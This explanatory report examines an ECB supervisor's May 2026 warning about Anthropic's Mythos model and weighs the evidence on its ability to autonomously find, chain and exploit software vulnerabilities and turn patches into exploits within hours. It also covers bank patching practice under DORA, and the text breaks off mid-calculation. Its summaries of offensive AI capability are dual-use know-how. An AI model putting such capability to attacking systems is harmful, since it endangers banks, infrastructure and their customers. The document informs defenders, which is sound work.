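# Frank Elderson's May 2026 interview on cyberattacks aided by Anthropic's Mythos

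## What Frank Elderson said and the background to it

In an interview on 13 May 2026, Frank Elderson, Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), urged euro-area banks to prepare at once for cyberattacks aided by a new kind of AI model. He was referring to Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), which he called "a game-changer in cybersecurity". The American company Anthropic had announced Mythos five weeks earlier and had given it only to selected organisations. Euro-area banks could not use it, and he thought this made it more urgent for them to act. He wanted them to search their systems for flaws with the AI tools they already had, fix even small flaws right away, and plan for failures at the outside services they depend on. The interview, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), appeared in the ECB's own Supervision Newsletter and is mostly about other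 topics.

### The ECB as a supervisor of banks

The ECB, best known for setting interest rates, has also supervised banks since November 2014, together with national authorities, through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. Supervisors regularly check that a bank is fit to operate, looking at how it lends, borrows and invests and whether it follows the EU's common rules. According to the Council of the EU's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*, the ECB directly oversees around 120 "significant" banks, which hold almost 85% of the euro area's banking assets. These are banks with more than €30 billion in assets or a weight of at least 20% of their home country's GDP. Elderson gave the Dutch journalists Ballegeer and Betlem (2026) a more recent figure of 111 in *Interview with Het Financieele Dagblad*. A Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and the national authorities, supervises each of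 these banks day to day, and the ECB reviews each bank's capital, liquidity, business model and governance once a year.

The ECB has separate staff for supervision and monetary policy. The Supervisory Board drafts supervisory decisions and, as the ECB explains, submits them to the Governing Council for adoption. Elderson has been the Supervisory Board's Vice-Chair since February 2021 and also sits on the Executive Board, which runs the ECB. The European Parliament approved an extension of his term on 10 February 2026, by 434 votes to 169 according to the Parliament's *European Central Bank*, and the Council of the EU then decided it. The interviewer's opening question says the Parliament had just extended the term. He stays in the post until 14 December 2028, as the ECB (2026) announced.

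His remarks were not legally binding. "We are a supervisor, not a rulemaker," he told Ballegeer and Betlem six days later. In the newsletter interview, when asked about the ECB's written guides for banks, he explained that binding obligations come from EU regulations and from directives that member states have put into national law. The guides only set out expectations that can start a dialogue with the bank. An interview has less formal standing than a guide, so his statement that banks "must" fix minor flaws right away created no new legal duty. Banks still had good reason to listen, because the ECB judges every year how well they manage their risks.

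The Supervision Newsletter comes out every three months, on the web and by email, for banks and the wider financial sector, according to the ECB's *Privacy statement for the Supervision Newsletter*. Its archive, *Previous Supervision Newsletters*, goes back to November 2016. Issues tend to have a fixed layout. The ECB's *Supervision Newsletter* (2026) for November, for example, opens with an interview, followed by a feature, some shorter articles and a page of figures. Because the ECB publishes the newsletter itself and no interviewer's name appears on Elderson's text, his answers are probably best read as prepared statements of the supervisor's position rather than unprepared replies to a reporter.

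### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and DORA

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it has been set up, that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. One example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which let anyone crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that makes use of such a flaw. Much of the skill in an attack has traditionally gone into turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

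A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet written a patch. Even after the maker publishes a patch, users remain vulnerable until they install it. Banks often wait because an update can break something else, and they install less serious patches in batches, less frequently.

Attackers can take advantage of that wait through patch reverse engineering. They compare the software before and after the update to see which lines the maker changed, work out what was wrong with the old ones, and attack systems that do not yet have the update. Attackers can also combine vulnerabilities that are minor alone into one serious attack, which is called chaining. For example, one flaw might give a stranger an ordinary user's access, and another might let an ordinary user take full control of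 the machine. Each may look tolerable by itself, but an attacker who has both can go from outside to full control.

Elderson also referred to DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks to manage their technology risks, test their defences and report incidents. It also extends oversight to critical suppliers such as cloud companies and lets supervisors test banks with realistic simulated attacks. "Operational resilience" means a bank's ability to keep its critical services running through a disruption and to recover afterwards. Capital does not directly provide this, because a bank with plenty of money can still be unable to make a payment.

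### Anthropic's announcement of Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), as an unreleased general-purpose model. The company had not trained it specifically for hacking and attributed its security skills to its general strength in writing code and reasoning about it over many steps. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

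Anthropic restricted the model because a tool that finds flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers. It said that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it eventually aimed to let customers use models of that class at scale. In the meantime it gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, the only bank among them. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, but it did not know how long that would last and expected others to have similar capabilities before long.

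### Seven questions about banking and one about Mythos

Mythos came up only in the last of the eight questions in Elderson's interview. The earlier ones covered the future of supervision, the competitiveness of European banks, the simplification of the ECB's procedures, its guides, the possible double-counting of risks in capital requirements, the length of inspections, and private credit (loans by funds and other non-bank lenders). The title comes from his view on competitiveness. He argued that European banks are held back by a market still split along national lines, not by capital rules. Banks make around 80% of their loans in their own country, and less than 2% of deposits sit in another one. The ECB's summary for the newsletter archive has the same emphasis, listing fragmentation first and AI developments "such as Mythos" last.

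In its summary, the ECB calls the cybersecurity concerns urgent, so the order does not imply that it thought Mythos unimportant. Elderson spent much of the interview offering banks some relief, promising quicker approvals, shorter inspection reports, fewer guides and cheaper reporting. In his last answer, he asked them to do more work and to change how they do it. He had already listed cyber threats and operational disruptions in his first answer among the risks that now make supervision more demanding, and had counted operational resilience as part of what keeps a bank sound.

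### The answer on Mythos

The interviewer asked Elderson what he, as a supervisor, thought of Mythos and how it would affect banks' operational resilience. He began by saying that a bank facing frequent and sophisticated attacks needs both strong finances and the ability to keep serving its clients. He then called Mythos a game-changer, and more than "another incremental improvement", but qualified this as the ECB's "current understanding". The ECB had no access to Mythos, which its president, Christine Lagarde, had described as a disadvantage earlier that month. Elderson cited no test or document, and was presumably relying on what Anthropic and others had published or told the ECB.

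He gave three respects in which he considered Mythos significantly more advanced than existing tools:

- It can find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, at a speed and scale "far beyond what we have seen before".
- It can quickly chain seemingly minor vulnerabilities into serious attacks, which until then had taken teams of experts several days.
- It can reverse-engineer patches at unprecedented speed, so that attacks which used to take weeks take hours, "or even faster".

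His wording on the last of these is a little loose. He spoke of turning patches "into exploitable vulnerabilities", but a patch reveals the location of a flaw that already existed and that remains in every system whose owner has not installed the update. Anthropic's April announcement makes similar claims about autonomy and chaining, and includes a case in which the model chained several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine. It has nothing comparable on patches, so the evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere.

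Elderson acknowledged that such tools, used responsibly, are valuable for improving a bank's own technology. His concern was that people with malicious intent might soon get them. He said the time before the capabilities became more widely accessible was uncertain but "likely short, maybe even very short", without giving a figure in weeks or months. He also thought more capable models could follow in quick succession, so a bank that prepared only for Mythos would have to start again with the next one.

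Next came access. Euro-area banks did not have Mythos, which he said had gone only to a limited number of organisations in the United States. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he went on, and he added that it made action even more critical. The reasoning is not spelled out, but it is easy to supply. Suppose that a bank with Mythos can find its own flaws before an attacker does. A bank without it has to find them by slower means, and yet the attacker who eventually turns up may have a tool as good as Mythos. Such a bank has more to do in the same time. (The argument assumes that the slower means find enough to be worth the effort.)

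He then said that banks should redouble their efforts to identify vulnerabilities, even minor ones, "using existing AI tools", none of which he named. He also said that they should urgently patch flaws they had regarded as minor and left for longer cycles. Again, he did not explain how this advice relates to the model's abilities. Because the model can chain flaws together, a minor one may become part of a major attack. Because it can quickly reverse-engineer patches, systems are in danger almost as soon as the maker publishes a patch they haven't installed.

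In the same answer, Elderson said that banks' responses would have to be specific to each bank, "risk-based and in line with DORA". That is in some tension with fixing even minor flaws right away, because a risk-based approach ordinarily means ranking problems and dealing with the worst first. Perhaps he meant that banks should rank flaws differently, taking into account that minor ones could be chained. He did not say so, and he set no deadline for "right away".

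Toward the end of his answer, Elderson said that attackers might also target other critical infrastructure that banks rely on, which could stop a bank from functioning even if nobody had broken into its own systems. He asked banks to update their resilience plans for a higher probability of severe disruptions. He referred them to the EU and national cybersecurity authorities for information, and named CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions. He also suggested watching other banks, especially those with access to Mythos, since a change in their priorities might reveal what they had learned. That is a rather indirect way for a bank to learn about its own weaknesses, and it shows how little the supervisor could offer at that point. The ECB was talking to other authorities and to the industry, and would share good practices "where we can".

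### How the press reported it

Reuters focused on the last answer in a report the same day. The short first version, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (Burger and Becker), covers the missing access, the line about inaction and the prospect of more capable models. It adds that large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged. It contains nothing on minor flaws, patching or outside infrastructure. Readers of papers that reprinted it, such as Free Malaysia Today (2026, under the same title), learned that Elderson wanted banks to act but little about what he wanted them to do.

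A longer version by Burger and Becker filled part of the gap. It added Lagarde's remark on the ECB's disadvantage and reported that Japan's three largest banks would probably be able to start work with Mythos in about two weeks. It also included the advice on patching. According to Reuters, Elderson said that banks "and the contractors they rely on" need to fix even minor vulnerabilities quickly, but in the newsletter he didn't mention contractors when he spoke of patching. The addition is a reasonable interpretation, given how much of a bank's software other companies maintain. Other accounts repeated it, such as *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* in Hong Kong's The Standard. Of the early accounts, *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*, in Cyprus's Politis, stayed closest to the whole answer, covering the model's capabilities, the existing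 AI tools and the outside infrastructure.

### What Elderson said on other occasions

Elderson spoke about the subject several more times in the following weeks, and some later articles combine his statements. The most consequential mix-up concerns how quickly patches can be reverse engineered. In late May he gave a separate interview to the Financial Times, ahead of a meeting on 26 May at which the ECB was to warn banks about the new models. Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) quotes him as saying in that interview that long-standing cybersecurity issues "need to be dealt with faster". The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*, which draws on the same interview, attributes to him the warning that AI can exploit a flaw "within minutes" of a fix's release. A few lines later it paraphrases the remark about access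 and inaction from the newsletter, without saying that the two come from different interviews.

In the May newsletter he had said hours, or even faster, so citing it for "minutes" overstates what he said there. The two statements are compatible, but they would lead a bank to different plans. With hours, a well-organised team may be able to test and install an urgent patch before an attack arrives. With only minutes, the bank would need to install patches almost automatically or rely on other defences in the meantime.

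The Next Web's later article *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* treated the sentence about inaction as the ECB's position and said Elderson's language showed "a hardening regulatory posture". That may well describe where the ECB was heading, but on 13 May the sentence was part of an answer in a newsletter and came with no instruction. The published text of his 19 May conversation with Ballegeer and Betlem does not mention Mythos.

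His fullest treatment of the subject came in a speech in Zurich on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026). He described the same three capabilities more cautiously. He said that tools like Mythos "appear to be" significantly more advanced, dropped the word "autonomously", and said that the models "can help" to reverse-engineer patches, without giving a figure in weeks or hours. But he went further on the consequences, arguing that the cost of finding and exploiting flaws could fall by orders of magnitude, which would let in attackers who had lacked the skill or the money. He named cloud providers, telecommunications, payment systems, electricity and water as the infrastructure he had in mind. He said that the matter was now a task for banks' top management and no longer for their security departments alone, and that banks needed to speed up from an andante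 to a presto.

In the same speech he announced a letter to the chief executives of all supervised banks. The OECD's *ECB and ESRB Urge Banks to Prepare for AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) records that by July banks had a deadline of 31 October to submit their plans.

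## What Mythos could do and how well the evidence supports the interview

Elderson cited nothing for his three claims, but by 13 May enough test results were public to check them. Most came from Anthropic, which in April had released a long technical report and a system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also published results in April and published more on the day of the interview. His claim about autonomous discovery and exploitation was the best supported, though mainly for exploitation. It was much less clear that Mythos was far better than earlier models at discovering vulnerabilities. The evidence broadly supported his claim about chaining flaws, but there was little to show that the flaws were minor or that the work would have needed a team. The claim about patches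 had the least support in May and has gained the most since.

### Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them

To find a vulnerability in a well-tested program, a researcher reads the code, guesses where one of its assumptions might fail, and runs the program to see whether the guess is right. Tools help with part of this. In fuzzing, for example, a tool feeds the program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. But a crash only shows that something is wrong. To write an exploit, the researcher has to turn the fault into some kind of control over the machine, in spite of defences meant to prevent exactly that, and few people can do it well. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical report, say that Mythos wrote some exploits in hours that professional penetration testers thought would have taken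 them weeks. (Penetration testers are people whom companies pay to try to break into their systems.)

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave Mythos a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies worked through them, starting with the most promising. A final copy checked each report and filtered out trivial ones. The work was "autonomous" in the sense that, in almost all cases, nobody helped after the first prompt, though people still chose the targets and paid for the runs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

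The clearest case of Mythos both finding and exploiting a flaw involved FreeBSD, another free operating system. The 17-year-old flaw let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. Mythos found it and wrote a working exploit within several hours. An outside research company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic already sold to the public, could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Mythos scanned the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of those.

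Anthropic compared Mythos with earlier models mainly through two tests of its own. In one, described in the system card, it took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the Firefox browser. Each model had five attempts per group, 250 in all, to use the crashes to take control of the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Mythos wrote 181 working exploits and got partial control in another 29 attempts. Opus 4.6 had earlier written two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

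The ninetyfold difference in these numbers probably overstates the general advance. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser, and almost every success came from the same two flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, an online transcription of the system card's charts, Mythos took full control in only 4.4% of attempts when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and Opus 4.6 did so in almost none. Mythos was still more capable, since altogether it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

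Anthropic's other test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from one (a basic crash) to five (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level three. Mythos caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and was the only model to reach level five, which it did on ten fully patched targets.

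Public benchmarks were of limited use by then, because Mythos had reached or neared the top of them. In every trial, it solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of security competition problems. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 0.83 against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Harder tests arrived nine days after the interview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities with 898 known flaws in widely used software. In Anthropic's own runs, with a two-hour limit and some standard defences switched off, Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

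The most careful outside attempt to separate the two skills is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits. On this index Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon after Mythos, was two or three months ahead. (Elderson had warned that Mythos would not be the end state. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 modestly better, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests.)

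The best models had already mastered every comparable benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations were finding. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Companies with access to Mythos gave similar accounts. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic says this is over ten times as many as Mozilla found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

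But these organisations had also begun to search much harder. Project Glasswing came with free credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Two pieces of evidence suggest this. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. And when Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, it reported five problems, one of which was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the advantage of Mythos in discovery probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying the findings that matter.

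The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writing that the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "is just not true". His short post gives no measurements to support this, and Epoch AI's more qualified view seems easier to defend. Elderson described both discovery and exploitation as "far beyond what we have seen before". That was a reasonable summary of the evidence on exploitation. The scale of discovery was new, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the model and how much from the money spent.

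### Chaining minor flaws into serious attacks

Attackers chain vulnerabilities because modern systems have several layers of defence, and one flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading memory that should be hidden. People who do this by hand need to know the system thoroughly and keep track of several incomplete attacks at once.

Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. In another case it combined four in a web browser. One of the Linux exploits, which joined flaws that were already public, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Some of the most alarming examples were only partly autonomous. Mythos built the first stage of its browser attacks unaided, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make them more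 serious. One became a web page that could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system.

So Mythos could chain vulnerabilities quickly. The report gives little evidence on whether they were "seemingly minor", because it mostly does not grade the individual flaws in each chain. Better evidence comes from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos on their own systems. According to Epoch AI, both noted that it could combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits, which helped them decide which small bugs to fix. This is testimony from users rather than a measurement, since there is no count of how often the attempts failed.

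### The simulated attack on a company network

AISI tested a broader kind of chaining, in which the attacker has to link many steps across a whole network. Its simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and take some programs apart to see how they work. AISI gives the model standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

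AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos did not finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers rather than the industrial part.

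AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, reports higher figures for a newer version of Mythos than AISI had first tested. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's participants had been using the newer version since April, while some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used the older one. AISI's first results had therefore understated the capabilities of the model already in use.

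These results roughly support the "several days" in Elderson's phrase "teams of experts working over several days", but none of the tests measured Mythos against a team. Twenty hours is two and a half working days for one person, and AISI says in general terms that Mythos could do things that would take professionals days of work. In the system card, Anthropic also mentions an unnamed outside partner's simulated corporate attack, which would take an expert more than ten hours and which Mythos was the first to complete. This may well be the same simulation, so it would be unwise to count it as separate confirmation.

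The same post of 13 May bears on Elderson's remark that Mythos was more than an incremental improvement. AISI estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than the eight months it had estimated in November. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above this trend. The size of the gap is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve hours, and Mythos solved all six every time. It did so within 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit that AISI deliberately keeps low to compare models over time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend,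 and Elderson's "current understanding" is consistent with either.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, later summarized the AISI results for a financial readership. Its July note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), compares the latest models, which can complete every step of The Last Ones, with models from the end of 2025, which completed 34% of it on average, or about 11 of the 32 steps. AISI doesn't state this average in the text of either post, but it plots curves for models of that period, such as Claude Opus 4.5. The ESRB reproduces an AISI chart in an appendix, so its staff presumably took the number from there. The figure is plausible, given that the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 50%.

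The contrast is less fair than the figure because it compares the new models' best runs with the old models' average run. On average, Mythos reached 69% in April, about twice as far as the late-2025 models, and it failed to finish in seven out of ten attempts. "Twice as far within half a year" would have been a better summary than a jump from 34% to 100%.

### Turning patches into exploits

An attacker who starts from a patch has much less searching to do than one looking for an unknown flaw, but the work used to require scarce expertise, particularly where the maker does not publish its source code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some past intervals. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw of 2023, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security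 company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. "Weeks" was therefore a fair description of how long exploits used to take.

There was less evidence for the new speed in May, and the best public evidence was in Anthropic's technical report. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. In the two cases they explain in detail, Mythos started with only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the change that had fixed it. According to the report, such work had historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

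This was suggestive, but the flaws were old and had been patched for over a year, so Mythos's training data might have included discussions of them. In a few cases it referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memory accounted for the results, because Mythos's exploits for previously unknown flaws were just as sophisticated. But they did not systematically time the model on new patches, and the comparison of hours with weeks in their report comes from the part about unknown flaws. Perhaps the ECB conflated the two kinds of flaw, or perhaps Anthropic or someone else had told it more. Either way, Elderson's figure went a little beyond what the public could check on 13 May.

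Better evidence followed within a month. A researcher and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which gives a model a flawed version of the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, along with the patch. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos took full control of the engine for 21 of 41 flaws, with the engine's own sandbox in place. No other model did so for any flaw with the standard set-up, though one did for two flaws with special tools. Anthropic ran its own models here too, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts. One of them noted that Mythos had carried out a plan he and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

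On 8 June, Xiao and colleagues published systematic measurements, missing until then, of how quickly Mythos could turn security fixes into exploits. They gave it 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, without internet access or the confidential reports behind the fixes. Mythos produced a reliable crash for 14 of them, the first in about 12 minutes. It had its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a newer public model, produced two working exploits, and Opus 4.6 produced one.

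The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. It was also more convincing because all 21 flaws dated from after the models' training data ended. Mythos could crash the system with 18 of them within six hours. With eight, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model managed this with any of the flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and took full control with one rated "unlikely".

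These results support "hours, or even faster" for writing the exploit, although some of the test conditions favoured the model. Xiao and colleagues count the fastest of three attempts for each flaw, and in the Firefox test the model attacked only the engine, not the complete browser. They also note that a real attacker still has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Elderson spoke of "conducting attacks" in hours, which goes beyond what these tests measured. But for a bank deciding how long it can leave a patch uninstalled, the time to a working exploit is probably the more useful number.

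### Doubts about the tests and the counts

AISI's test networks are easier targets than a bank's. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model starts inside the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, and a later AISI post lists the same gaps. In the system card, Anthropic likewise limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security, and reports that Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

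The tests arguably also understate the model's abilities in some ways. Its results were still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and a well-funded attacker could allow more tokens. Its failure at Cooling Tower, which in April looked like a limit on its abilities, lasted about a month. AISI is building simulations with active defences, which should help settle the matter. Until those results are available, it would be a mistake to infer from The Last Ones that Mythos could break into a large bank, and Elderson did not say that it could.

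A more basic worry is that so much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the model. In April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so it could not safely describe them and outsiders could not check them. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. These can later prove that Anthropic had a certain document in April but, as Carlini and colleagues concede, they prove nothing about its contents. Schneier on Security objected in June that the company was still in effect asking people to trust it, and that there was "something fishy about the data". The objection has some force for the number of vulnerabilities found, but less for the model's ability to exploit them, because AISI ran its own tests and ExploitBench checked Anthropic's.

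Mythos's severity ratings have held up less well as reviewers have checked more of its findings. In April, outside experts hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all of them from outside firms, had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% of these were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. The first 198 may have included the clearest cases, since Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first.

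Maintainers, who know how people use their software, have been even harsher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings about five months into the project for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that judging severity is one of the model's strengths. Garrity, who works for the security data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings from its public ledger (245) than the ledger listed as fixed (202), while its dashboard listed 421 fixes. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck had noticed such cases in June, including a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which AISLE had provided a fix well before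 Anthropic's report.

Schneier also found it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted that as of 22 May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The low share probably has more to do with how much work a repair takes than with the model, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

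In the November dashboard, 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed were real vulnerabilities, a higher share than in May. But that figure covers findings of every severity and includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic calls the number of patches a slow but more reliable guide to the impact of its findings. Even the 629 cannot all be credited to Mythos, because the dashboard goes back to November 2025 and combines Mythos's findings with those of other Claude models.

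## Why small flaws need prompt fixes and what prompt fixing costs

Elderson thought banks took too long to install patches, particularly for flaws they regarded as minor, and he asked them to fix those right away. Shorter waits are well justified, especially for systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Treating every minor flaw as urgent is harder to justify, because updates sometimes break things and the people who test them have limited time. By July the ECB itself was advising banks to prioritize their repairs and keep their systems stable.

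### How a bank handles a flaw

A bank usually learns of a vulnerability from the software's maker or from scanning tools, which compare the versions on its machines with lists of known flaws. Most published flaws have a severity score between 0 and 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker needs an account and how much control the flaw gives. A flaw that lets any stranger run programs on a server will usually score above 9, while one that shows a logged-in user a little data they should not see might score 4.

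That score describes the flaw in general, so the bank must then assess the danger to its own systems. According to the ESRB, financial firms typically consider how severe the flaw is, how likely someone is to exploit it, how an attack would affect the system, and whether existing protections reduce the danger. A severe flaw on an isolated test machine can therefore rank below a moderate one in the online banking system.

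Next, staff install the patch on a copy of the system and check that everything that depends on the system still works. Someone else must approve the change before the bank installs the patch on its live systems, often at night or over a weekend, with a plan for undoing it if something goes wrong.

Minor flaws have traditionally waited because most of the work of patching is the same whatever the patch fixes. Testing a payment system takes about as long for a trivial repair as for a vital one, so testing trivial repairs together saves a lot of effort. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* gives 30 to 60 days as the typical patching cycle for large organisations. Some allow longer. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* gives the department's teams between 14 and 90 days to deal with penetration test findings.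 The 14-day limit applies to critical issues, and teams must also reduce the danger from these by some other means within 24 hours.

### What DORA's technical standards require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements DORA, sets detailed, binding rules for how banks in the EU handle vulnerabilities. A bank must automatically scan the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a week. It can scan other systems less often, depending on their importance and risk. It must record every vulnerability it detects, including minor ones, and track each until it is resolved. It must also track the third-party software libraries, including open-source ones, that its critical services use.

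The bank must prioritise patches, taking into account how serious the flaw is, how important the affected system is and what risks that system runs. It must also set deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for when it misses them. But the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. A bank that gives itself 90 days for minor flaws is presumably within the law if it can justify the choice. Elderson's "right away" is stricter than anything in the regulation.

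The same regulation also deliberately slows banks down. According to its preamble, changes, "regardless of their scale, carry inherent risks" and could seriously disrupt a business. The people who approve a change must therefore be independent of those who ask for it and carry it out. The bank must test the change in a controlled way and have a procedure for reversing it. The ESRB acknowledges that such rules are needed for stability but may delay a bank's defence against a fast-moving threat.

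In an emergency, a bank can install an urgent patch under "adequate safeguards" and complete the documentation, assessment and approval afterwards. A bank that wanted to do exactly what Elderson says could therefore treat minor patches as emergencies. But most patches are minor, so review before installation would become the exception, which can hardly be the purpose of the rules.

### How long a flaw stays open to attack

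A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what is at stake in the length of the cycle. Suppose that the maker publishes a patch on day zero, and count from there both the time until the bank installs it and the time until an attacker has a working exploit. Then:

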